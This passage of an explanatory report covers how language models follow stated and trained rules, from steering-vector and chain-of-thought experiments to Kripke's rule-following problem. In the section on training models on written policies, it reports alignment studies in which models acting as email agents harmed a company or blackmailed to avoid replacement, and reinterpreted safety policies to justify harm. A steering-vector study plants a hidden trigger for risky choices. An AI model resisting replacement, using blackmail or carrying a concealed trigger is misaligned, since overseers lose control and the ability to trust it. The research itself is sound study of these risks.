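Most errors in IFScale at high loads were omissions, but an instruction to include a word leaves little room for any other mistake, so this doesn't show that models mainly lose instructions. A model can also omit something when the instruction is still available to it. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which requirements accumulate over a conversation of up to 20 turns, repeating all of them at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The original wording was already in the prompt, and the models could evidently satisfy many of the requirements they had been breaking,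 so they must have failed to find or use them.

The same is true of some instructions that lose a conflict. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama towards the system prompt, it produced whichever kind of list the system prompt had requested. The vector they added did not specify the kind of list, so the model still had access to the instruction it would otherwise have ignored.

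## Instructions learned in training and rules written out in reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt contained the instruction or examples that conveyed it. A model can also follow an instruction it learned only in training, in which case attention heads have no text in the prompt to read it from. Models that reason in writing before they answer can also write a rule into the context, where later tokens can attend to it.

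### Learning a program from its text

In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues tested whether a language model can execute a program after training on its code. They generated short Python functions that use loops, conditions and arithmetic to turn one integer into another. The functions were new, so the models could not have known them. The main training schedule had two stages, followed by a test.

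1. In the first stage, the model trains on the code of 100 functions and on 30 worked examples of each, written as word problems.
2. In the second stage, it trains on the code of 100 other functions, with no examples of what they do.
3. In the test, the prompt identifies a function from the second group and gives an input, but leaves out the code. The model has to produce the output.

Let $s$ be a function's code, $c$ the words that identify the function, $x$ an input and $y$ the correct output. The training reduces two different losses:

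$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decl}} = -\log p(s\mid c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}} = -\log p(y\mid c,x)$$

The second stage reduces only the left-hand loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the code but doesn't directly reward correct outputs. If the model can still execute the new functions, the first stage must have taught it a general link between a function's code and its behaviour.

Qwen3-14B gave the right output for the new functions 37 per cent of the time after both stages, but had little or no success after either stage alone. Models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt. They learned better from code than from equivalent descriptions in English, and the training prompts had to introduce the code in varied wordings. Writing out intermediate steps also helped, though larger models sometimes succeeded without doing so.

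Cook and colleagues compare this training to partial evaluation in computing. An interpreter runs a program on an input. Partial evaluation fixes the program in advance and turns the interpreter into a specialised version that needs only the input. Similarly, a model with the code in its prompt uses both $s$ and $x$, while the trained model needs only $x$ and something to identify the function. But a partial evaluator should preserve the program's behaviour exactly, and the trained model's 37 per cent accuracy is far from that. The comparison also leaves open what the weights contain. The model might have a specialised circuit for each function, or it might recall the memorised code and interpret it when it answers.

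According to the paper's subtitle, an instruction is worth 100 examples. This figure comes from a test in which Qwen3-14B executed functions about as well after training on their code as after training on 100 worked examples of the same function. In both cases, the model had already completed the first stage, so the figure applies to a model prepared to learn from such texts. That stage used 3,000 worked examples. If each new text saves 100 examples, the model has to learn 30 new functions before the savings equal the examples used to prepare it.

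Learning from code can also make a model's accuracy more even across inputs, which this count doesn't measure. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o three invented ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When it learned from examples in which some shifts were much more common than others, it was less accurate on the rarer ones. Its accuracy varied less between shifts when it learned from the ciphers' code. Training on both gave the best results.

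### General statements that change particular answers

Executing a function in this way is a demanding case of out-of-context reasoning, in which statements from a model's training data change its answers to prompts that don't repeat them. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in *Taken out of context* (2023). They trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that was described as answering in German. The training data contained no German replies by Pangolin, but a model prompted to answer as Pangolin could reply in German to a question about the weather. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, so the model had to combine information from two documents.

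This worked only when the training data contained many paraphrases of each description. Accuracy was about zero when the data repeated one wording. With 300 paraphrases each, models succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named the company. Larger models did better.

GPT-3, one of the models Berglund and colleagues used, could already write German, so training only had to connect that ability with a name. Cook and colleagues' models had to learn a new multi-step procedure. An explanation of the first case may therefore not apply to the second.

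### How much a single vector explains

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in many situations by adding almost the same vector at every token. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by training small additional matrices in one layer and leaving the original weights unchanged. Across 40 tokens from two unrelated passages, nearly all the vectors these matrices added lay along one direction.

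They then left out the matrices and trained a single steering vector. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning on three of their four kinds of task. After training on a task that rewarded risky choices, the model also described itself as inclined to take risks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents general concepts such as risk, and that many of its circuits use them. Pushing the model's state towards one of these concepts would then change its behaviour well beyond the training examples.

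These tasks reverse the Pangolin experiment. The training data contained particular choices or inputs and outputs, and the test asked for the general description behind them. A vector for "German" that the model adds whenever it reads "Pangolin" could work similarly, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. In their tasks with invented names for cities and functions, they also added the vector only at the tokens of the name. Because they decided when to apply it, the vector explains only what the model does once it has recognised the name.

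A constant vector can sometimes produce conditional behaviour. In the fourth task, the model had to choose risky options only if the prompt contained a trigger, and adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt was enough to produce this behaviour. When the researchers restored the last token's original query vectors, the trigger stopped working. The added vector apparently changed the queries so that attention heads attended to the trigger when it was present. However, neither this vector nor fine-tuning enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

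It is harder to see how one vector could teach a model a function it has no concept of. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this using subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from training on a "teacher" model's responses about unrelated subjects. The trait was the ability to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and a steering vector optimised for the task explained 39 per cent. On inputs unlike those in training, the student explained 29 per cent, but the vector explained only 11 per cent.

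Their results for counting letters were similar. The best vector raised accuracy from 27.3 to 48.8 per cent, while the best student reached 59.8 per cent. For counts outside the training range, accuracy was zero with the vector and 11.1 per cent for the student. These vectors acted at a single layer, and neither task began with a written rule. But the results suggest one vector can make a model imitate a new skill on familiar inputs without giving it a method that works much beyond them. Cook and colleagues' functions, with their loops and conditions, probably require more than one vector too.

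Training may also have to build a general link between statements and their consequences, as Cook and colleagues' first stage does. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) studied this in a very small attention model and reports that the model learned to draw the same kind of inference for new cases when its value and output matrices were separate. When the two were merged into one matrix, the model fitted the training data equally well but only memorised it.

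### Training models on written policies

Developers train instructions into a model's weights so that it will follow their safety policies without needing them in every prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI put the relevant policy in the system prompt, had a model reason about it and respond, and then deleted the policy from the prompt before training on the result. This trained the model to cite a policy it could not see. A second model with access to the policies then scored responses during reinforcement learning.

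In OpenAI's published example, a user writes to o1 in a simple letter cipher, asking for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request in its written reasoning, refers to the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Earlier methods used such policies only to label or grade training examples, so models trained that way never learned the policies' wording.

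This training data combines the policy's content with examples of how to apply it, so the results don't show how much the policy text contributes by itself. Several later projects also combine the two. *STAR-1* (2025) provides an open version with policies for eight categories of harm, and *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) pairs short rules with illustrative cases.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that general statements determined what models learned from identical examples. Before training models on example conversations, they trained them on documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. In one test, they taught two copies of Llama 3.1 8B the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by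 affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models acting as a company's email agent would do something harmful to avoid being replaced. The table gives the share of tests in which they did.

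| Model | Original rate | After example conversations with written reasoning | After documents, then example conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column corresponds to deliberative alignment without its reinforcement learning stage, so it may understate what the full method can do. With far more example conversations, Qwen3-32B also reached a rate close to zero without the documents. The documents alone worked much less well than the documents and example conversations together.

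*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that training on documents about the company's constitution for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail in a similar test from 65 to 19 per cent. Training on examples of the model behaving well in situations much like the tests reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent, and using responses that also explained the reasons for the behaviour reduced it to about 3 per cent.

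By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported in March 2026 that such documents had little lasting effect. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, and another copy on documents about systems that chose to behave badly. After training in reasoning, the two copies differed on questions close to the documents but not consistently in ordinary conversations or agent tasks. The documents described fictional choices and did not explain rules for the model. OpenAI also left out later safety training, so the experiment lacked the example conversations that Li and colleagues found necessary.

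The form of the documents may also matter. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unwanted behaviour to a special token and found that documents with examples of the behaviour reduced misalignment more than documents that only described it. However, the descriptive documents contained only about half as much text.

### Written steps as memory

When o1 cites a policy, it turns something stored in its weights into text that its later computation can use. A transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers and, as *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) points out, has no memory of its own that it can update along the way. But every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it. This lets it carry out procedures too long for a single pass through its layers.

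*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) showed this with long multiplication. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on the task with and without written steps. The model was almost always right with the steps, but began to struggle with three-digit numbers without them. Accuracy did not fall when the steps were reduced to numbers and symbols, so the model mainly needed the values stored in them.

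In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a model multiplies 8493 by 7. The last digit gives 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. The next digit gives 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, so it writes 5 and carries 6, and it ends with 59,451. When the researchers changed the first carry from 2 to 4, the second step became 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 and the model ended with 59,471. The model used the written carry the way a computer program uses the value of a variable.

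The model did not always use what it had written. In another problem, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in a multiplication by 1. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave the original number as the product. It had apparently learned to copy any number multiplied by 1, which makes the carry irrelevant. Such shortcuts were the most common reason an edit failed to change the result.

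### Whether the written steps cause the answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model uses the steps it writes down. They gave it chains of two to six invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and it had to write down each item it reached. The researchers then replaced one of these items with another that led, through the remaining facts, to a different, known answer. If the model used the replacement, it should give that answer.

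In Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of cases. Patching the item's internal state at layer 8 did so in 76.9 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent for patches at random positions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. But a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Editing the text is the more direct test of whether the written text influences the answer. Both tests show a strong influence in Qwen3-4B. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of patching fell from 68.4 per cent with two facts to 29.7 per cent with six.

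Models rely much less on a written step when they can easily reach the answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model then answered wrongly in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of error explains little of this difference, since changing numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 per cent of cases on difficult arithmetic problems from that last set.

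A model that answers correctly after a step in its reasoning is corrupted may still have used that reasoning. It could have noticed the error, which requires reading the step, or worked from the question and the earlier steps. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recovery from explicit correction, but the language model that judged the responses classified between 4.0 and 89.2 per cent of the recoveries as silent, depending on how they worded its instructions. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also finds that changing one step often has little effect, and attributes this to redundancy in the reasoning.

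The influence of the text also depends on when the model writes it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. The model's confidence typically jumped at one particular sentence, and its answer hardly changed after that. This point came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. Much of the later text consisted of checks and expressions of doubt that made no difference to the answer.

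Scalena and colleagues then altered 20 per cent of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of cases when the altered numbers came before the jump, and in 95 per cent when they came after it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers removed the later text in the first condition but kept the intact earlier text in the second. They also studied only cases in which reasoning had clearly improved the model's confidence, so the figures don't show how often written reasoning matters overall.

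### Applying a rule that is written down

Most of these experiments changed intermediate results, such as a carried digit or an item in a chain. They provide less evidence about whether a general rule in the reasoning has the same influence. Researchers could test this directly in o1's example by replacing the policy's prohibition with a permission partway through the reasoning and checking whether the model then helped the user.

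A model can fail to apply a rule even when the rule is written in its prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt included instructions to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change the answer on finding a counterexample. These instructions helped with short and moderately long sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

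A model can also leave out a rule it has available. In a case from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a big fox starts with seven "ashen frosts". It loses three "forbidden voids" in a celestial garden, and each void lost removes two ashen frosts. The correct answer is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, but the model applied only the first rule and answered 7.

A model can cite a policy and still misjudge what it requires. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on a specification containing only rules, it reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of tests. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the reasons for the original rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

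Written steps reduce the work that the network has to do between one token and the next, but it still has to carry out each step. Zhu and colleagues found a limit to how much of this work a model could do in a task of finding the best path through a grid of numbers. When they merged neighbouring steps, so that the model had to perform up to three operations before recording a result, accuracy on larger values fell almost to zero. In the multiplication, the model writes 65 after 9 × 7 + 2 without writing down how it got there, and any explanation it gives afterwards may describe a different method from the one it used. Adding instructions for that step would only give it more text to apply, which is the regress problem.

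## What it means for a system to contain a rule

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), gave the regress problem its best-known form in a dialogue about a proof from Euclid. The Tortoise accepts two statements:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to conclude (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other.

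1. The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks it to accept that too, and writes it down as C.
2. The Tortoise accepts C. It now has three statements but still hasn't drawn the conclusion, and whether Z follows from A, B and C together is a further question. Achilles writes down D, which states that it does.
3. The same question then arises about A, B, C and D, so Achilles has to add E. Months later he is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

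Each new statement only adds a premise, and the conclusion still has to be drawn. The same is true of the instruction "state the antonym" and the word "tall". Adding "if the instruction asks for an antonym and the word is 'tall', give the antonym of 'tall'" only adds a third sentence to apply. If every application needed a further statement, nobody would ever reach the answer "short".

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this regress to argue against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a suitable rule and then carrying it out. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly, and if doing it well required first considering another rule, they could never begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* summarizes his conclusion as knowing how being logically prior to knowing that. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*,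 gives the example of an instruction manual, which is useful only to someone who knows what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. The manual could explain these things, but the reader would need other skills to follow the explanation.

The regress shows only that some applications of a rule must happen without consulting a statement. This is true of both people and machines. A computer's processor can fetch a stored instruction to add two numbers, but it needs no second instruction about how to obey the first, because its circuits do the adding. A language model's fixed weights play the same role in processing the text of the prompt. The regress does not rule out that stated rules sometimes guide behavior, or that some structure underlies the applications that no statement guides.

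Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Paul Boghossian argues that following a rule seems to involve inferring what it requires in a given case, but inference is itself a prime example of following a rule. Crispin Wright concludes that in the most basic uses of language, nothing really guides us. But Carroll's argument rules out only guidance by an endless series of statements, so some other kind of state could still guide us.

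### Consulting a rule, embodying one and merely fitting one

Suppose an online shop's software reads the line "orders over £50 ship free" from a file each time a customer pays. That line is an explicit rule, and editing it changes what customers pay.

A coin sorter can embody a rule without storing a statement of it. Coins less than 20 mm across drop through a slot, and larger ones roll past it. The rule is implicit in how the machine works, since this one slot determines the route of every coin.

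Behaviour can also fit a rule that plays no part in producing it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. If all the cats have pointed ears and slit pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, the network's answers fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. The network may respond only to pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would test this, because the two rules give different answers for it.

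Comparing inputs with outputs is enough to show that a system's behaviour fits a rule. Showing that the system embodies the rule requires evidence about the causes inside it. Showing that it consults an explicit rule requires finding a statement of the rule and showing that the system uses it.

Budding holds that neural networks lack explicit knowledge of rules because they process inputs through their weights instead of looking up statements in a database. This is a reasonable claim about weights, but a prompt can contain a general statement that attention heads can read. A language model told to give a word's antonym may therefore use an explicit rule in its context, even if its ability to apply that rule is at most implicit.

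### One cause behind many answers

Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed a criterion for when an unstated rule is more than a convenient description. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. Every sentence with the name "a" is about John, and every sentence with the predicate "F" means that someone is bald. Two speakers could understand the same hundred sentences even if one had learned each sentence separately and the other had learned the twenty words and how to combine them.

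The difference shows when the speakers learn or forget something. If the second speaker forgets what "a" means, they stop understanding all ten sentences about John at once, whereas the first speaker could forget any one of them and still understand the other nine. Davies added that revising a meaning also reveals the difference.

Under Davies's general test, as Budding quotes it, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some component acts as "a causal common factor" in all the transitions from input to output that share the corresponding pattern. The word "knowledge" is controversial because such a state need not be a belief, and the system may lack the concepts to express it. For this report, it is enough that the rule corresponds to a real cause of the system's behavior.

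The criterion excludes lookup tables. Two programs might each give the antonym or the comparative of 500 adjectives. One has a table of 1,000 entries, such as "antonym, tall: short". In the other, the instruction sets a switch that determines which relation the program computes for any adjective. The two programs give identical answers, but changing one entry in the table changes one answer, while flipping the switch turns all 500 antonyms into comparatives.

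The table program also has a common cause, the routine that searches the table. But the program uses that routine for comparatives too, so disabling it would stop both tasks. The common cause has to match the pattern that the rule describes, so an experimenter has to check that the intervention affects every case the rule covers and leaves other cases unchanged. Budding calls these two measures generalisation and specificity.

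The switch explains why all the answers are opposites, but not why the opposite of "tall" is "short". That is a separate fact that even a perfect English speaker has to learn. A common cause for regular comparatives could explain more, because adding "-er" to an adjective determines the comparative itself.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that language models differ from Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. Language models produce text that is absent from their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount. However, a model that is not a lookup table does not necessarily use a single switch. It might use several shortcuts, each covering some of the adjectives. By the Evans–Davies criterion, it would then have several narrow rules instead of one general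 rule.

Budding applies the criterion to an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J. They edited one MLP module in the middle layers so that the model would associate the Eiffel Tower with a different city. The new location then appeared in answers to differently worded prompts, while most unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding considers this "preliminary evidence" that the model's answers about the tower's location have a common cause.

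Both generalisation and specificity were imperfect. A later replication also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where tracing had located the fact, so a successful edit may override the usual cause instead of changing it. A rule that covers different phrasings of one fact is also much narrower than "give the opposite", which has to work for any adjective.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his criterion. He argued that one mechanism can handle all the relevant inputs only if they share a feature that engages it. But in a network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical, as long as similar meanings produce nearby vectors that the network processes in the same way.

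Repeated words pose less of a problem in transformers than in the networks Davies had in mind, because "coffee" starts out as the same vector in both phrases. "Antonym" and "opposite" start out as different vectors, and the network must map them to a shared state for one mechanism to handle both. Interventions can test whether this mapping occurs.

### Plus and quus

Even if experimenters find one cause behind a family of answers, they still have to say which rule it embodies. Saul Kripke raised a problem for any such answer in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his example. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

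$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All your past answers fit both functions. If you meant quus, the answer that accords with your past usage is 5.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what made your word "plus" stand for addition and not for quus. Better memory or self-knowledge wouldn't help you answer, because the sceptic allows you perfect access to every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, then asks which of these facts determines what you meant.

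Saying that you learned a general procedure, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't answer the sceptic, because your past use of "count" was also finite and can be reinterpreted in the same way. Adding more statements solves neither Kripke's problem, which is what a statement requires, nor Carroll's regress, which concerns the step from a statement to an act.

A more promising reply is to inspect how the machine works. If a calculator adds column by column, carries digits, and has no part that checks for numbers of 57 or more, it will display 125 for 68 + 57, so "quus" is the wrong description of what it does. Inspection can rule out many such rival rules, which largely answers the practical worry for ordinary sums.

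Knowing a system's mechanism does not rule out every alternative rule, because mechanisms are finite. An eight-digit calculator cannot display the sum of 99,999,999 and 1, although addition is defined for every pair of numbers. Its workings are equally compatible with addition and with a function that differs from addition only beyond the calculator's range. We cannot settle which function it computes by saying that it would go on adding if it had more columns of the same kind, because choosing that extension over others already treats it as an adder.

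Mechanisms can also err. Suppose a calculator drops every carried digit, so that 19 + 19 gives 28. It may be a faulty adder or a working machine for adding without carrying. A complete description of its parts would explain why it displays 28 but wouldn't settle whether 28 is a mistake. We can appeal to what the designer intended, but the sceptic will then ask what makes it true that the designer intended addition rather than adding without carrying.

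### Dispositions, simplicity and other people

According to one family of answers, to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum. The sceptic objects that human dispositions are finite and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Simon Blackburn answered the first objection with the example of a glass, which is disposed to break in countless places it will never reach. Boghossian replied that we can imagine the glass on a distant star without changing the glass, whereas a person who could add numbers of any length would need a brain unlike any human's.

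Jared Warren's more recent version, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts only the answers a person stably gives in normal conditions, without interference from things like drink or exhaustion. This handles occasional slips well, but not the errors of someone who forgets to carry every time, even when rested. To count these answers as errors, Warren would have to assume that the person means addition, which is what the account is supposed to explain. In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland (2024) reports a related objection by Guardo, who asks why dispositions to answer correctly should determine meaning while dispositions to err do not.

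David Lewis proposed that some functions are more natural candidates than others for the rule a person is following. Quadding large numbers would be a change from what the person did before, and nothing in the person corresponds to that change. Inspecting a mechanism can provide similar evidence, since a quus machine would need an extra part to detect the threshold where quus departs from addition. But simplicity can't always identify mistakes. A machine that drops the carry is simpler than one that adds properly, so on simplicity alone 28 would be its correct answer.

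Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about the individual alone. On this account, we may say that Jones means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough and her wrong answers aren't bizarre. This gives other people a standard, which the mechanism lacked, for calling 28 a mistake and correcting it. But the community's past answers are finite too, so the sceptic can ask what determines its next correct answer. Critics also argue that the solution undermines itself, because it relies on a norm for when we may say that Jones means addition, and complying with that norm is itself a case of following a rule.

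John McDowell rejects the sceptic's assumption that understanding a rule always requires interpreting it. His view agrees with Carroll's and Ryle's point that some applications of a rule must happen without a further statement of how to apply it. It does not identify which states of a machine, if any, would amount to understanding.

### Kripke's problem in language models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a model's training data to the finite history of use in Kripke's example. They argue that a benchmark only tests another finite set of cases, so success on it does not establish that the model has acquired the general rule. They propose testing whether models can form an abstract rule and keep applying it as the cases become harder.

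In one test, a model read a word problem about eggs and wrote its structure as a formula, $(a-b-c)d$. It then used its own formula to solve a problem with the same structure but different quantities. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved about 90 per cent of the new problems directly. When they had to use their own formulas, Qwen3-32B solved 86.9 per cent and Qwen3-8B solved 72.0 per cent. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary quantities, but only 90 to the most demanding quantities.

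In another test, the prompt gave a rule for adding numbers one pair of digits at a time, and the models had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 per cent of five-digit problems and 39 per cent of 35-digit problems. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to zero. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of steps. The other 66 matched the results of the rule, but the written steps don't show that the model followed it.

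Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully learned to use abstraction and recursion. They expect a model that has learned a rule to get worse gradually on longer problems instead of collapsing. But even a constant chance of error per digit would reduce a success rate of 90 per cent at 5 digits to about 48 per cent at 35, which is not far above Qwen3-32B's result. The same calculation gives about 25 per cent for Llama, so its fall to zero needs another explanation. Neither is a current frontier model.

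These are useful tests of whether a model applies a stated rule reliably. Even perfect scores wouldn't refute Kripke's sceptic, since a model that got every 35-digit sum right could still depart from addition at 36 digits. Failures don't show that a model follows a quus-like rule either. People also make mistakes in long sums, and we do not usually conclude that they mean something else by "plus". The researchers could score the answers only because they had already decided that addition was the standard.

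Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that following a rule requires a place in a shared practice, where others can challenge what one does, demand reasons and impose sanctions. A machine can produce outputs that match the rule of addition without having such a place. On this view, no behaviour could show that a language model follows rules, because following a rule depends on the model's place among other participants. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that place.

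The argument relies partly on Kripke's claim that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as applying a rule correctly. But this applies equally to an isolated person, and language models are not isolated, since people rank their answers during training and correct them in use. Fenoglio could reply that correction isn't enough, because a model undertakes no commitments and bears no responsibility. That reply excludes models mainly because they lack accountability, and the plus and quus example does not show that following a rule requires accountability. A pupil can presumably learn to follow the rule for addition before anyone holds them responsible for much. Philosophers who reject the community solution also have no reason to accept Fenoglio's criterion.

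### What caused the answer and what makes it right

Fenoglio's position is compatible with finding one internal cause behind all of a model's antonyms. Experimenters can investigate what caused an answer by changing the model's internal states, but what makes the answer correct is a normative question that depends on what the instruction means and what the person who gave it wanted. For example, filter heads can explain why a model picks "Peach" from a list, but not why a peach counts as a fruit.

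Barman and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss shared practice. They note that a practice may determine which answers count as correct without explaining what capacity produces them. A capacity can also produce an answer without making it correct.

Some of Kripke's demands don't apply to the causal question. Reiland distinguishes between what a person means by a word and what a mental state represents. Meaning has to guide speakers and justify their use of the word from their own point of view, but representation doesn't, because people don't normally do it intentionally. By the same reasoning, an experimenter who claims that a network embodies a rule need not show that an attention head has a reason for what it does. The problems of finitude and error remain, so the experimenter still has to say which inputs the claim covers and which outputs count as failures.

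Suppose that a model answers "tiny" when asked for the antonym of "tall". Patching might show that this answer and the answer "cold" for "hot" both depend on the same internal state. That would be good evidence of a common cause, which would be just as real even though one of the answers is wrong. But the experimenter has to rely on what "antonym" means in English to call "tiny" wrong.

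## Whether the evidence needs a description in terms of rules

In the 1980s, psychologists and linguists argued over whether forming the English past tense requires a stored rule. Most English verbs add "-ed". Children who already say "came" often say "comed" for a time as well, and the usual explanation was that they had discovered the rule and were applying it too widely. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a small neural network that made similar errors without storing any such rule. Its input represented the sounds of a verb and its output the sounds of the past tense, and it learned only the strengths of the connections between them. The network got common irregular verbs right at first, then began adding "-ed" to them, and eventually recovered. It also formed the past tense of many verbs it had not been trained on. The rule "add -ed" describes much of this behaviour,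 but the network used the same connections to produce regular forms such as "looked" and irregular forms such as "came".

In a 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince traced the temporary errors to the training schedule. The network practised on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then suddenly received 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. They argued that children's vocabularies don't change so abruptly. The network also gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail", which is hard to explain as a misused rule, since adding "-ed" leaves the verb intact. Because it received only the sounds of verbs, it could not give both "rang" for "ring" and "wrung" for "wring". Pinker later developed the view that people use a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones.

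Paul Smolensky took a position between these two in the same year. He compared symbolic rules to Newtonian mechanics, which gives good predictions in many conditions although quantum mechanics describes the underlying process more exactly. On this view, a rule can be a useful approximation of what a network does, but it should fail in some cases, and only the more exact description explains which. Smolensky treated consciously following a rule stated in words as a separate case. A language model given a written instruction combines the two cases, because the statement is in its input but a network of the kind Smolensky had in mind has to apply it.

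### Symbols in current networks

Yang and colleagues argue that networks can develop symbolic mechanisms through training, citing heads in Llama that turn tokens into abstract roles and roles back into tokens. These mechanisms are symbolic to a degree. In a traditional symbol system, the processing of a symbol doesn't depend on what it stands for, but Llama's role representations still contain some information about the particular tokens.

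Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), who include Webb, give symbols a different role in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the representations and steps it uses to solve it. They argue that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem, while neural networks increasingly explain how the system solves it.

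Their argument starts from abilities that psychologists once took as evidence that the human mind uses symbols. One is systematic compositionality, which lets anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understand "cats chase dogs". Another is the ability to produce new structures. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If networks show these abilities when measured by the standards applied to people, the abilities can't prove that people process symbols.

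This is a strong objection to inferring symbols from behaviour, but it doesn't rule out finding them inside a network. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement traditional symbolic systems, though they expect the answer to be somewhere between that and having no use for symbols. Their view is compatible with the heads found in Llama.

They also assume that symbolic systems generated the data that networks train on. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, dispute this for natural language. In their account, speakers learn a vast network of constructions, which are patterns that pair a form with a function. A construction can contain fixed words as well as open slots, and its use depends on context, frequency and similarity to other expressions. For instance, the pattern "<time period> ago" lets people understand "three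 rest stops ago", even though a rest stop is not a period of time. Rules that combine broad categories of words also allow sentences that English speakers find odd, such as "Explain him the problem".

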